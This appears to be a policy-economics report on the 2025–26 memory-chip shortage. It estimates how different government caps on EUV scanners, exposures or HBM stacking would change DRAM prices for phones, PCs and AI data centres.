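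PC makers also lowered the specifications of their machines. In January 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) described weaker notebook shipments and possible cuts in specifications. By October, PC brands were reducing the storage in mainstream models. Memory sold separately had already become more expensive. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), an analysis for the venture investor Contrary, reports that the price of 32-gigabyte DDR5 kits more than doubled in the second half of 2025. That December, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to supply larger customers.

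Older kinds of memory became scarce too. The large makers had been leaving DDR4 and DDR3 to smaller companies, such as Nanya in Taiwan, whose revenue rose from $627 million to nearly $4.2 billion in a year. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip reached $27.50 in October 2026, or $3.44 a gigabit. This was more than the price of the newer DDR5 chip a month earlier, which was $3 a gigabit.

The direct effect on overall inflation is much smaller than one might expect from these prices. DRAM makers' revenue in the third quarter was $151 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase of about $605 billion at an annual rate. If 44% of the increase came from buyers outside the data centres, they paid about $266 billion a year more, which is around 0.2% of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. Mark-ups along the supply chain could add to this, and the effect would be larger in countries that spend more on electronics.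 Official price indices may also record a price increase when a phone has less memory but sells for the same price.

### What caused the rise

The fall in device sales gives a rough idea of how buyers respond to memory prices. If sales fell 20% while the price of memory rose to 4.5 times its old level, each doubling of the price reduced sales by about 10%. That is an elasticity of 0.15, meaning that sales fall about 0.15% for each 1% rise in the price. The elasticity of demand for memory should be higher, since device makers can also put less memory in each device. A range of 0.15 to 0.3 seems reasonable, but these are guesses from a single year in which demand was also changing.

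At those elasticities, the price reaches 4.5 times its old level only if demand at the old price exceeds supply by 25% (4.5^0.15 = 1.25) to 57% (4.5^0.3 = 1.57). An explanation of the shortage has to account for a gap of about that size.

The wafers that moved to HBM while prices were rising can explain only a modest part of the increase in ordinary DRAM prices. Many analysts start with this explanation. S&P Global (2026) blamed the diversion of production to HBM for the tightening supply of other DRAM, and TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026) likewise argues that HBM crowded out ordinary memory. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM's share of the three large makers' wafers will grow from 18% at the end of 2025 to 22% at the end of 2026. The share left for ordinary DRAM falls from 82% to 78%, a loss of about 5%. That loss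 alone would raise prices by 18 to 40%, but they rose by about 350%.

HBM looks more important if the comparison is with a world without it. Switching that 22% to ordinary DRAM would increase its wafers by 28%, enough to close at least half the gap. But in that world, AI companies would also have bought much more ordinary memory. Much of the disagreement about HBM's role comes from mixing up the two comparisons.

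**Demand for server memory** probably explains most of the rise. On the same assumptions as before, server buyers got about 66% more bits in 2026 than in 2025. The increase equals about a quarter of all the memory made in 2025, and more than half of it was diverted from buyers outside the data centres. These figures include HBM and flash, so they can't isolate DDR5, but Counterpoint's revenue data also support this explanation. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter, while DDR revenue rose 500%.

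AI agents are one reason for this demand. They run ordinary software, such as browsers and databases, on general-purpose processors that use DDR5 or LPDDR5. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes servers moving from one such processor for every four GPUs towards one for every GPU. Counterpoint says each general-purpose processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

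**Few new factories.** Production barely responded to high prices because memory makers lacked cleanrooms, although that lack did not start the shortage. Patel says that memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. By his account, demand from longer AI contexts took about a year to affect prices, and makers took another three to six months to begin building. A factory then takes two years to build. IT之家 reports that Counterpoint expects most of the large new factories not to start production until 2028.

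Burch suspects that AI companies bought more memory than they needed. She reports that stocks of DRAM fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy up to 900,000 wafers a month from Samsung and SK hynix. She calculates that OpenAI's planned 10-gigawatt Stargate project needs only 3 million wafers, less than 30% of what it would buy in a year at that rate. One of her explanations is that OpenAI wants to keep memory scarce so that people can't run AI models on their own devices.

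Done correctly, her arithmetic gives a larger surplus. She assumes 3 million processor boards that use half a wafer each, or 1.5 million wafers in total. Patel's figure of 170,000 wafers per gigawatt gives 1.7 million, close to the corrected number. Her argument is weakest on deliveries. A South Korean presidential adviser described the 900,000 wafers as an order for 2029, and Samsung and SK hynix together could make only about 1.3 million a month in February 2026, so OpenAI could hardly have been taking 900,000 already. The announcement may still have raised prices by frightening other buyers into ordering early.

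The evidence for ordinary precautionary buying is better. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) reports that large cloud companies began stockpiling DDR5 for their servers in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, PC makers were buying heavily because they expected shortages in 2027. Some of the apparent server demand was therefore stockpiling, but nobody has published a count of the stocks that would show how much.

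Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that manufacturers are restricting shipments. Han's industry sources expect supply from the largest manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce instead expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as manufacturers expand. Han's sources may be describing the memory left for smaller buyers, since TrendForce had already seen manufacturers tighten supply to PC companies and to firms that assemble memory modules.

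TrendForce reported that makers' stocks were historically low in the second quarter of 2026. Those stocks should have grown if makers were holding back finished chips on a large scale. There is much stronger evidence that makers held back on building factories after real losses. Their choice to serve data centres first affected which buyers ran short, but not the total amount of memory.

### When a DDR5 wafer earned more than an HBM wafer

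The shortage reversed the usual advantage of making HBM over DDR5. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E cost more than four times as much per bit as DDR5, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit, so a wafer of HBM earned at least a third more than a wafer of DDR5. TrendForce estimates, from die sizes, yields and prices per gigabit, that in the first quarter of 2026 a wafer made into 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules earned more than a wafer of HBM. It also found that DDR5 had become more profitable.

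The timing of price talks explains much of the change. HBM buyers agree on prices for a year at a time. Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 supply in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, and secured much lower prices for HBM3E. DDR5 prices then rose every quarter.

Makers used the difference in two rounds of talks. In late 2025 some moved capacity towards DDR5 and were able to reopen HBM3E contracts they considered too cheap. TrendForce changed its 2026 forecast for HBM prices from a fall to a slight rise. However, ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports Counterpoint's finding that HBM prices were still lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

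Makers had a stronger position in the second round, over HBM4 for 2027. In June 2026 TrendForce expected them to divide their wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM according to the price HBM buyers agreed to, and expected the contract price of HBM to rise to several times its earlier level. By November it estimated that HBM4 would cost $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

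Even the top of that range may not restore HBM's lead in revenue per wafer. At three times the wafer area per gigabit, HBM sold at $5.50 a gigabit brings in as much per wafer as ordinary DRAM sold at $1.83, slightly below the third-quarter average of $1.90 for all DRAM. Makers evidently consider more than revenue per wafer, since TrendForce still expects HBM's share of wafers to reach 30% by the end of 2027. They may want to keep Nvidia and other large customers for the years after the shortage.

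### Earlier shocks

The 1986 semiconductor agreement between the United States and Japan is the closest precedent for government limits on memory supply. Japanese companies then made most of the world's DRAM. The agreement was meant to stop them from selling below a "fair market value" based on their costs, and Japan's trade ministry pressed them to reduce output. In April 1987 the United States put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods because it considered Japan in breach. Demand then recovered, and American computer makers faced a severe shortage in 1988. Japanese memory makers collected much of the extra profit from the shortage.

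A fire in September 2013 cut supply more abruptly by stopping production at SK hynix's plant in Wuxi, China, which made about half of the company's DRAM and more than a tenth of the world's. Spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, rose by about a fifth within days. The loss of output was larger than the 5% that ordinary DRAM lost to HBM in 2026, but prices rose far less. Buyers knew the loss was temporary, and the plant recovered within months. There was also no surge in demand comparable to the one from AI.

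The last large boom peaked in 2018, when server modules cost about $1 a gigabit, according to Counterpoint. The average price for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly twice that, although the two measures cover different products. Prices fell sharply in 2019 and again before the losses of 2023, so makers have recent reasons to fear building too much.

### Forecasts for 2027

TrendForce expects prices to keep rising in 2027, but more slowly. On 18 November 2026 it forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise 5 to 10% in the first quarter, 3 to 8% in the second and 0 to 5% in each of the last two. Together these increases would leave prices at the end of 2027 8 to 31% higher than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expects smaller increases through the first quarter and stable prices from around the middle of the year.

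A week later, TrendForce forecast DRAM revenue of $1.15 trillion for 2027, up 69% from 2026, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). More than half of that growth has already happened. The forecast implies revenue of about $680 billion for 2026, and subtracting the first three quarters leaves $236 billion for the fourth. Four quarters at that level would bring in $944 billion, 39% more than in 2026, with no further change in prices or shipments.

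According to *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026), Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese module maker Team Group, thinks the shortage will get worse in 2027 as memory makers commit more supply to long-term agreements. These agreements cap the price of nearly half the volume that buyers purchase. They protect large customers but leave less supply for everyone else. TrendForce also warns that the supply of DRAM for PCs could shrink. If HBM's share of wafers rises from 22% to 30%, ordinary DRAM will lose about 10% of its wafers before counting new capacity, twice the loss in 2026.

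Forecasts of memory prices have been poor throughout the shortage. For the fourth quarter of 2025, TrendForce first predicted a rise of 8–13%, then 18–23%, and finally reported 45–50%. Between January and February, it raised its forecast for the next quarter from 55–60% to 90–95%. In August 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast 2027 revenue of $1.08 trillion for all memory, including flash, which is less than TrendForce now expects from DRAM alone. In its latest revision, in November, TrendForce lowered its figure for 2027.

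Memory may also become expensive enough to hold back other spending on AI. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) forecast that DRAM and flash would make up 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when total spending would rise another 50%. Spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would then fall by 9% in 2027 (1.5 × 32 ÷ 53 = 0.91). TrendForce has since lowered its revenue forecast, so the cut could be smaller.

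## What each kind of cap would do to memory prices

A blunt cap would worsen a memory shortage like that of 2025 and 2026. A limit on stacking or on finished stacks would ease it by returning wafers to ordinary memory. In either case, the size of the price change would depend on how much buyers cut their purchases when memory becomes more expensive.

### How strongly buyers respond to price

Economists usually write the price elasticity of demand (the percentage fall in purchases for each 1% rise in price) as a negative number, but this section omits the minus sign.

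The most detailed estimate of how DRAM sales respond to price comes from Siebert and Zulehner, in *The Impact of Market Demand and Innovation*. They used quarterly data from 1974 to 2004 on twelve generations of chips, from 4 kilobits to 1 gigabit. When one generation became 1% more expensive, its sales fell by about 3.03%. That figure is much too high for a cap, because buyers could switch to another generation. In the same equation, a generation's sales rise by 1.85% when its substitutes become 1% more expensive. If every generation's price rose by 1%, sales would therefore fall by about 3.03 − 1.85 = 1.18%.

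Even 1.18 is probably too high for a sudden cut. DRAM prices in those decades mostly fell as makers gained experience, and buyers had years to design products around cheaper memory. A phone maker that learns of a shortage can't redesign the phones it will sell three months later.

In a 1999 investigation, *Dynamic Random Access Memory*, the US International Trade Commission gave two reasons why demand for memory responds weakly to price in the short run. Most companies it asked said that DRAM had no close substitute, and DRAM generally made up less than 10% of the cost of a PC. At a 10% share, a 1% rise in the price of memory makes a PC only 0.1% more expensive. If PC sales have a price elasticity of 1.5, they fall by 0.15%. At a 30% share, they fall by 0.45%, so buyers should respond more strongly as memory takes up more of the cost of a device.

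Device makers can also use less memory. *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (2026) describes a new class of cheap PC modules with one 32-bit channel instead of the usual two, for machines with only 8 gigabytes.

The boom of 2017 and 2018 gives another rough estimate. According to I-Connect007's *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?*, DRAM cost 47% more per gigabit in January 2018 than a year earlier, while growth in shipments had slowed to an average of 13%. The elasticity depends on how fast shipments would have grown at the old price. It is about 0.16 if they would have grown 20%, the rate the makers were planning for 2018, and about 0.56 if they would have grown 40%, as they did in 2016.

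| Evidence | Elasticity | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Siebert and Zulehner | 3.03 | One generation becomes more expensive |
| Siebert and Zulehner, both effects added | 1.18 | All generations become more expensive |
| Boom of 2017–18 | 0.16 to 0.56 | Response within about a year |
| Shortage of 2025–26 | 0.15 to 0.3 | Response within about a year |

No published estimate seems to separate short-run from long-run demand elasticity for the whole DRAM market. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) say in *Memory Mania* that elasticity is "always a hot debate". The illustrations below assume an elasticity of 0.3 for the first year or so and 0.5 for two or three years.

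If demand has the same elasticity at every price, the new price after a cut in supply is:

new price ÷ old price = (1 − cut)^(−1 ÷ elasticity)

For example, a 10% cut in supply raises the price by 42% at an elasticity of 0.3, because 0.9^(−3.33) = 1.42. The price rises by 23% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by 9% at Siebert and Zulehner's combined figure of 1.18. The formula probably overstates the effect of large cuts, because buyers respond more strongly once memory makes up most of a device's cost.

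### When a cap on scanner deliveries starts to bind

A delivery cap affects prices only once memory makers would be using more scanners without it. Patel expects that to happen in 2028 or 2029, once makers have the cleanroom space for more scanners.

TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* suggests an earlier date. TrendForce expects the three large makers to increase their bit supply in 2026 and 2027 mainly by moving to newer nodes, with only modest increases in wafer starts. Moving to a newer node can add a lot of memory without a new building. Samsung's 1c node gives about 70% more bits per wafer than its 1a node at the same yield, according to Patel and colleagues. But newer nodes generally need more EUV, and Patel points out that a line can't change node until its scanners are in place.

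The two accounts are compatible. A shortage of cleanrooms limits the number of wafers, so the main way to get more bits is to move to newer nodes. A delivery cap would obstruct that move. Each additional EUV layer on 100,000 wafers a month takes 1.2 million passes a year, or the work of two scanners. Moving 500,000 wafers a month to a node with three more EUV layers would take about 30 scanners, more than a third of what ASML expects to be able to build in 2027.

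If scanner deliveries stopped at the end of 2026, this would probably not reduce memory supply until around the end of 2027. A scanner that arrived in early 2027 would need months of assembly, and its first wafers would need several more months in the line. Supply could even be slightly higher for a while, because lines that didn't change node would avoid the downtime for replacing tools and the low initial yields.

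The larger effect would come with the new factories of 2028. SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, has spoken of doubling capacity in five years, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). If SK hynix doubled its 550,000 DRAM wafers a month and each wafer took six EUV passes, the additional wafers would need 67 scanners.

For illustration, suppose bit supply would grow by 20% a year without a cap. With a freeze, it would still grow by 20% in 2027 but by only 10% a year in 2028 and 2029.

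| Year | Supply below the no-cap level | Price above the no-cap level, elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2028 | 8% | 34% | 19% |
| 2029 | 16% | 79% | 42% |

*Illustration of a freeze on deliveries from the end of 2026.*

The table compares prices under a cap with prices in the same year without one, so memory could become cheaper than in 2026 and still cost more than it would have without the cap. The right-hand column is the better guide for 2029, because buyers would have had time to adapt.

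Prices could also rise before the supply of memory fell. During the pandemic, according to Patel and colleagues, buyers placed two or three orders for the same memory because they feared running short, and makers could not tell these orders from real demand. A freeze announced two years before it reduced supply would give buyers a good reason to do this again.

### A cap on exposures

An exposure cap would reduce output once the wafers already past their EUV steps had left the factory, probably within three or four months. Contract prices could rise at the next quarterly negotiation.

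A 10% cut in EUV passes would reduce DRAM supply by less than 10%, because some DRAM is made without EUV. CXMT and the smaller makers, which don't use it, had about 12% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq. Micron's older nodes don't use it either. Suppose, for illustration, that three-quarters of the world's DRAM bits need EUV and every factory loses 10% of its passes. Supply then falls by 7.5%, and the price rises by 30% at an elasticity of 0.3, or 17% at 0.5.

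DDR4, which makers can produce without EUV, could once have absorbed some of the shock, but *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* cites a forecast that DDR4 capacity in late 2026 would be only 25 to 33% of its early-2025 level. Three Taiwanese companies, Nanya, Winbond and Powerchip (PSMC), hold most of what remains. CXMT would gain more from an EUV cap, since it could sell DDR5 at the higher price without losing any output. Its revenue had already doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026.

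High prices normally end a memory shortage by paying for new factories. In 1995 and 1996, after two years of high prices, companies announced about 50 factories, and Patel and colleagues report that prices fell by more than 60% as supply caught up. An EUV cap would block most of that response. Prices would stay high until buyers adapted or makers either got more bits from each EUV pass or expanded production using DUV.

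### Who gets the remaining wafers

A shortage affects some buyers more than others. Suppose that data centres buy half of all memory with an elasticity of 0.1, and that everyone else buys the other half with an elasticity of 0.5. A 10% cut in supply then raises the price by 43%. Data centres buy 3.5% less and everyone else buys 16.5% less, so phone makers, PC makers and other ordinary buyers bear more than four-fifths of the cut.

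The assumed elasticities are guesses, but the direction is well supported. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* says that availability is replacing price as the market's main concern, because AI data centres treat memory as a critical resource. Patel says that AI companies also sign longer contracts and earn higher margins from their own customers. According to TrendForce, makers sent most of their additional supply to servers in the second quarter of 2026 and sharply reduced the supply of consumer DRAM. *Demand Destruction*, by techstock01, quotes a forecast by the market-research firm IDC that smaller phone vendors in particular would "struggle to secure and/or pay for adequate supply".

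It is less obvious that makers would protect HBM at the expense of ordinary memory. Analysts' estimates from March 2026, reported by Garg, allow a test. They expected SK hynix to earn $147 billion from ordinary DRAM in 2026 and $28.7 billion from HBM. The company runs about 6.6 million DRAM wafers a year. If 35% of them become HBM:

HBM: $28.7 billion ÷ 2.31 million = about $12,400 a wafer.

Ordinary DRAM: $147 billion ÷ 4.29 million = about $34,300 a wafer.

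Even if HBM took only a quarter of the wafers, ordinary DRAM would earn 1.7 times as much per wafer as HBM. HBM earns more only if its share of wafers is below about 16%, far less than any estimate for SK hynix. A maker that simply maximised revenue at 2026 prices would therefore respond to a blunt cap by cutting HBM first.

But AI buyers could offer more at the next yearly negotiation. The 42% rise in the earlier illustration would take ordinary DRAM from $1.90 to $2.70 a gigabit. HBM would then have to sell for three times that, or $8.10, to earn as much per wafer. That is $2.60 more than the highest price TrendForce forecast for HBM4 in 2027.

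For a Rubin accelerator with 288 gigabytes, the difference is about $6,000. A gigawatt of capacity holds roughly 640,000 of these accelerators by the earlier estimates, so it would cost about $3.8 billion more, or 8% of the $50 billion that Patel gives for the whole gigawatt. The memory in a $200 phone with 4 gigabytes would cost $26 more, or 13% of the phone's price. AI companies could probably afford the increase more easily than buyers of cheap phones.

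Besides offering higher prices, large technology companies have apparently offered to pay for whole production lines at SK hynix and to buy EUV scanners for it, according to a Reuters report relayed by the newsletter ARPU. But AI companies can't absorb every price increase. Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* projects that memory will take about 30% of large cloud companies' data-centre investment in 2026 and 36% in 2027. These shares are large, though well below TrendForce's estimates.

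A blunt cap would probably reduce the supply of memory for cheap phones and PCs first. HBM might lose some wafers until its buyers renegotiated, but would likely regain them within a year. The memory dies in Micron's current HBM need no EUV passes.

### Wafers freed by a limit on HBM

A stacking cap or a quota on finished stacks would work in the opposite direction. Suppose HBM takes a share *s* of all DRAM wafers and a limit cuts its wafers by a fraction *c*. The limit frees *s* × *c* of all wafers, and ordinary DRAM already had 1 − *s*, so:

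growth in ordinary DRAM = *s* × *c* ÷ (1 − *s*)

The best current figure for *s* is TrendForce's estimate of 22% for the three large makers at the end of 2026. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* cites a TrendForce figure of 23%. At a 22% share, halving HBM gives 0.22 × 0.5 ÷ 0.78 = 14% more ordinary DRAM.

| HBM's share of wafers | Cut in HBM wafers | Growth in ordinary DRAM | Price change, elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
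|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 12.5% | −32% | −21% |
| 22% | 25% | 7% | −20% | −13% |
| 22% | 50% | 14% | −36% | −23% |
| 30% (forecast for late 2027) | 50% | 21% | −48% | −32% |

*Illustration. It assumes that makers use every freed wafer and that demand for ordinary DRAM does not change.*

A 36% fall would lower the third-quarter average price from $1.90 a gigabit to about $1.22, still more than two and a half times the price a year earlier, in 2025.

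Under a quota on finished stacks, better yields would add to this gain. If yields rose 20% after the quota halved HBM output, makers could fill the quota with a sixth fewer HBM wafers, and ordinary DRAM output would be 16% above its original level instead of 14%.

### Why prices might fall less

Freed wafers would take about five months to reach customers as DDR5, so supply would not change for the first quarter or two. Long-term agreements, which cover nearly half of purchases, could delay the effect on prices further. If they set a minimum price as well as a maximum, only purchases outside them would become cheaper at first.

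**AI demand for other memory.** AI companies that lost HBM would buy some other memory instead, which could cancel the benefit. Halving HBM frees 11 of every 100 DRAM wafers. The next illustration shows how many of those 11 wafers AI companies would take back if they replaced all the memory they had lost.

| What AI companies do | Wafers they take | Ordinary DRAM left for others | Price change, elasticity 0.3 |
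|---|---|---|---|
| Buy no replacement | 0 | +14% | −36% |
| Match the lost capacity with DDR5 or LPDDR | 4 | +9% | −26% |
| Match the lost bandwidth with GDDR7 | 7 | +5% | −15% |
| Match the lost bandwidth with LPDDR5X | 33 | −28% | Three times as high |

*Illustration, using the earlier estimates of capacity and bandwidth per wafer.*

The last case is unrealistic, because processors don't have enough edge to connect that much LPDDR. But if AI companies replaced only a third of the lost bandwidth with LPDDR, they would use up all the freed wafers. A government that wanted cheaper phones as well as slower AI would have to closely monitor accelerators that use LPDDR.

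A limit on HBM could also reduce AI demand for ordinary memory. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, one general-purpose processor with 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR serves two GPUs, or 750 gigabytes per GPU. Making that much LPDDR takes about a quarter of a wafer, nearly as much as the GPU's HBM. If a limit on HBM meant fewer GPUs, it would free almost twice as many wafers as the formula predicts. If Nvidia instead built the same number of GPUs with less HBM on each, it would still need as much LPDDR, and only the HBM wafers would be saved.

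Memory makers might leave some of the wafers freed from HBM unused, because they would be better off as a group if none of them expanded ordinary DRAM output. In the earlier illustration, halving HBM output raises ordinary DRAM output by 14% and lowers its price by 36%, so the makers' combined revenue from ordinary DRAM falls by 27%.

Each maker's incentive to raise output depends on its market share. Samsung has about 38% of the market, so 1% more output from Samsung raises world supply by 0.38%. At an elasticity of 0.3, the price falls by about 1.3% and Samsung loses revenue. At 0.5, the price falls by less than 0.8% and Samsung gains. Micron, with about 21%, would gain in both cases. Samsung therefore has the strongest reason to hold back, at least in the first year.

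IDC (2026) blames the shortage partly on large makers deliberately putting profit and advanced nodes ahead of volume. Patel and colleagues describe the opposite pressure. Once a company has paid for a factory, it does better to keep running wafers as long as the price covers its running costs. Even so, makers let factory utilization fall to as little as 50% in past downturns, compared with about 95% in a boom. Governments could make withholding supply harder by publishing the number of wafers each maker starts, which inspectors would already know under a stacking cap.

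Lower prices would also discourage investment. If makers cancelled some of the factories due in 2028, ordinary memory would lose part of the gain within a few years.

### Reserved wafers, exemptions and tradable allowances

Governments could try to soften a blunt cap instead of replacing it. The remedies differ mainly in whether HBM makers can get back the EUV passes they need.

| Remedy | Effect on ordinary memory | Reopens the route to HBM? |
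|---|---|---|
| Wafers reserved for phones and PCs | Protects those buyers, at the expense of servers | No, if inspectors check the masks |
| Exemption for whole memory factories | Removes nearly all the harm | Yes, completely |
| Exemption for ordinary DRAM only | Removes nearly all the harm | No, if inspectors check the masks |
| Tradable EUV allowances | Moves the harm to whoever values memory least in money | Yes, for buyers who can pay |

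Reserving wafers for ordinary products would concentrate the cut on data centres. If phones, PCs and other ordinary products use half of all DRAM and keep their full supply, a 10% overall cut becomes a 20% cut for servers and HBM. At an elasticity of 0.3, the price of server memory would more than double in this illustration, while the price of phone memory would stay the same.

Such a gap would attract resellers. A phone company with reserved LPDDR could earn more by selling it to a maker of AI servers than by building cheap phones. Inspectors would have to compare each company's allocation with the devices it shipped. AI companies could use the resold LPDDR in place of HBM, even though the reservation wouldn't increase HBM production.

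An exemption for whole memory factories would be simple to write, but it would remove the cap on HBM, because HBM and DDR5 are made on the same lines. Logic chips would still be capped. But logic takes only about 1.2 million of the 2 million EUV passes needed for a gigawatt of Rubin, so if governments exempted memory without reducing the quota, the same number of capped passes could support two-thirds more AI capacity. To prevent this, they would have to cut the quota by the number of passes memory had been using. They would also have to stop Samsung, which makes both memory and logic, from moving an exempt scanner to a logic line.

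Exempting only ordinary DRAM avoids this, but it relies on checking the via mask to identify HBM. A government that could do this check reliably could limit HBM wafers directly, without restricting other memory. The EUV cap would then be useful only for logic chips.

Tradable allowances would give each factory a number of EUV passes that it could use or sell. Economists usually like such schemes because the passes go to whoever would lose most without them, which keeps the total cost of the cap down. Here, trading would work against the cap's purpose because passes would tend to move towards AI. At $1,000 a pass, a gigawatt of AI capacity would cost $2 billion more, or 4%, and the memory in a $200 phone with 4 gigabytes would cost about $6.50 more, or 3% of the phone's price. The increases are similar in proportion, but AI buyers are much less sensitive to price. HBM needs only about 8 to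 13% of the world's passes, and its buyers could probably outbid others for all the passes it needs.

Speculators might buy allowances too. Patel suggests that someone could pay ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten scanners two years later, then sell that right once chipmakers ran short of scanners. He doubts that ASML would agree. Speculators could do something similar with allowances without ASML's consent, unless governments let only chipmakers hold them and made unused ones expire.

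A government could let factories trade allowances and still restrict AI by issuing one kind for HBM and AI processors and another for all other chips, and banning trades between the two. Phone and PC memory would then compete for EUV passes only with other ordinary chips, but inspectors would again have to check which masks each factory used.
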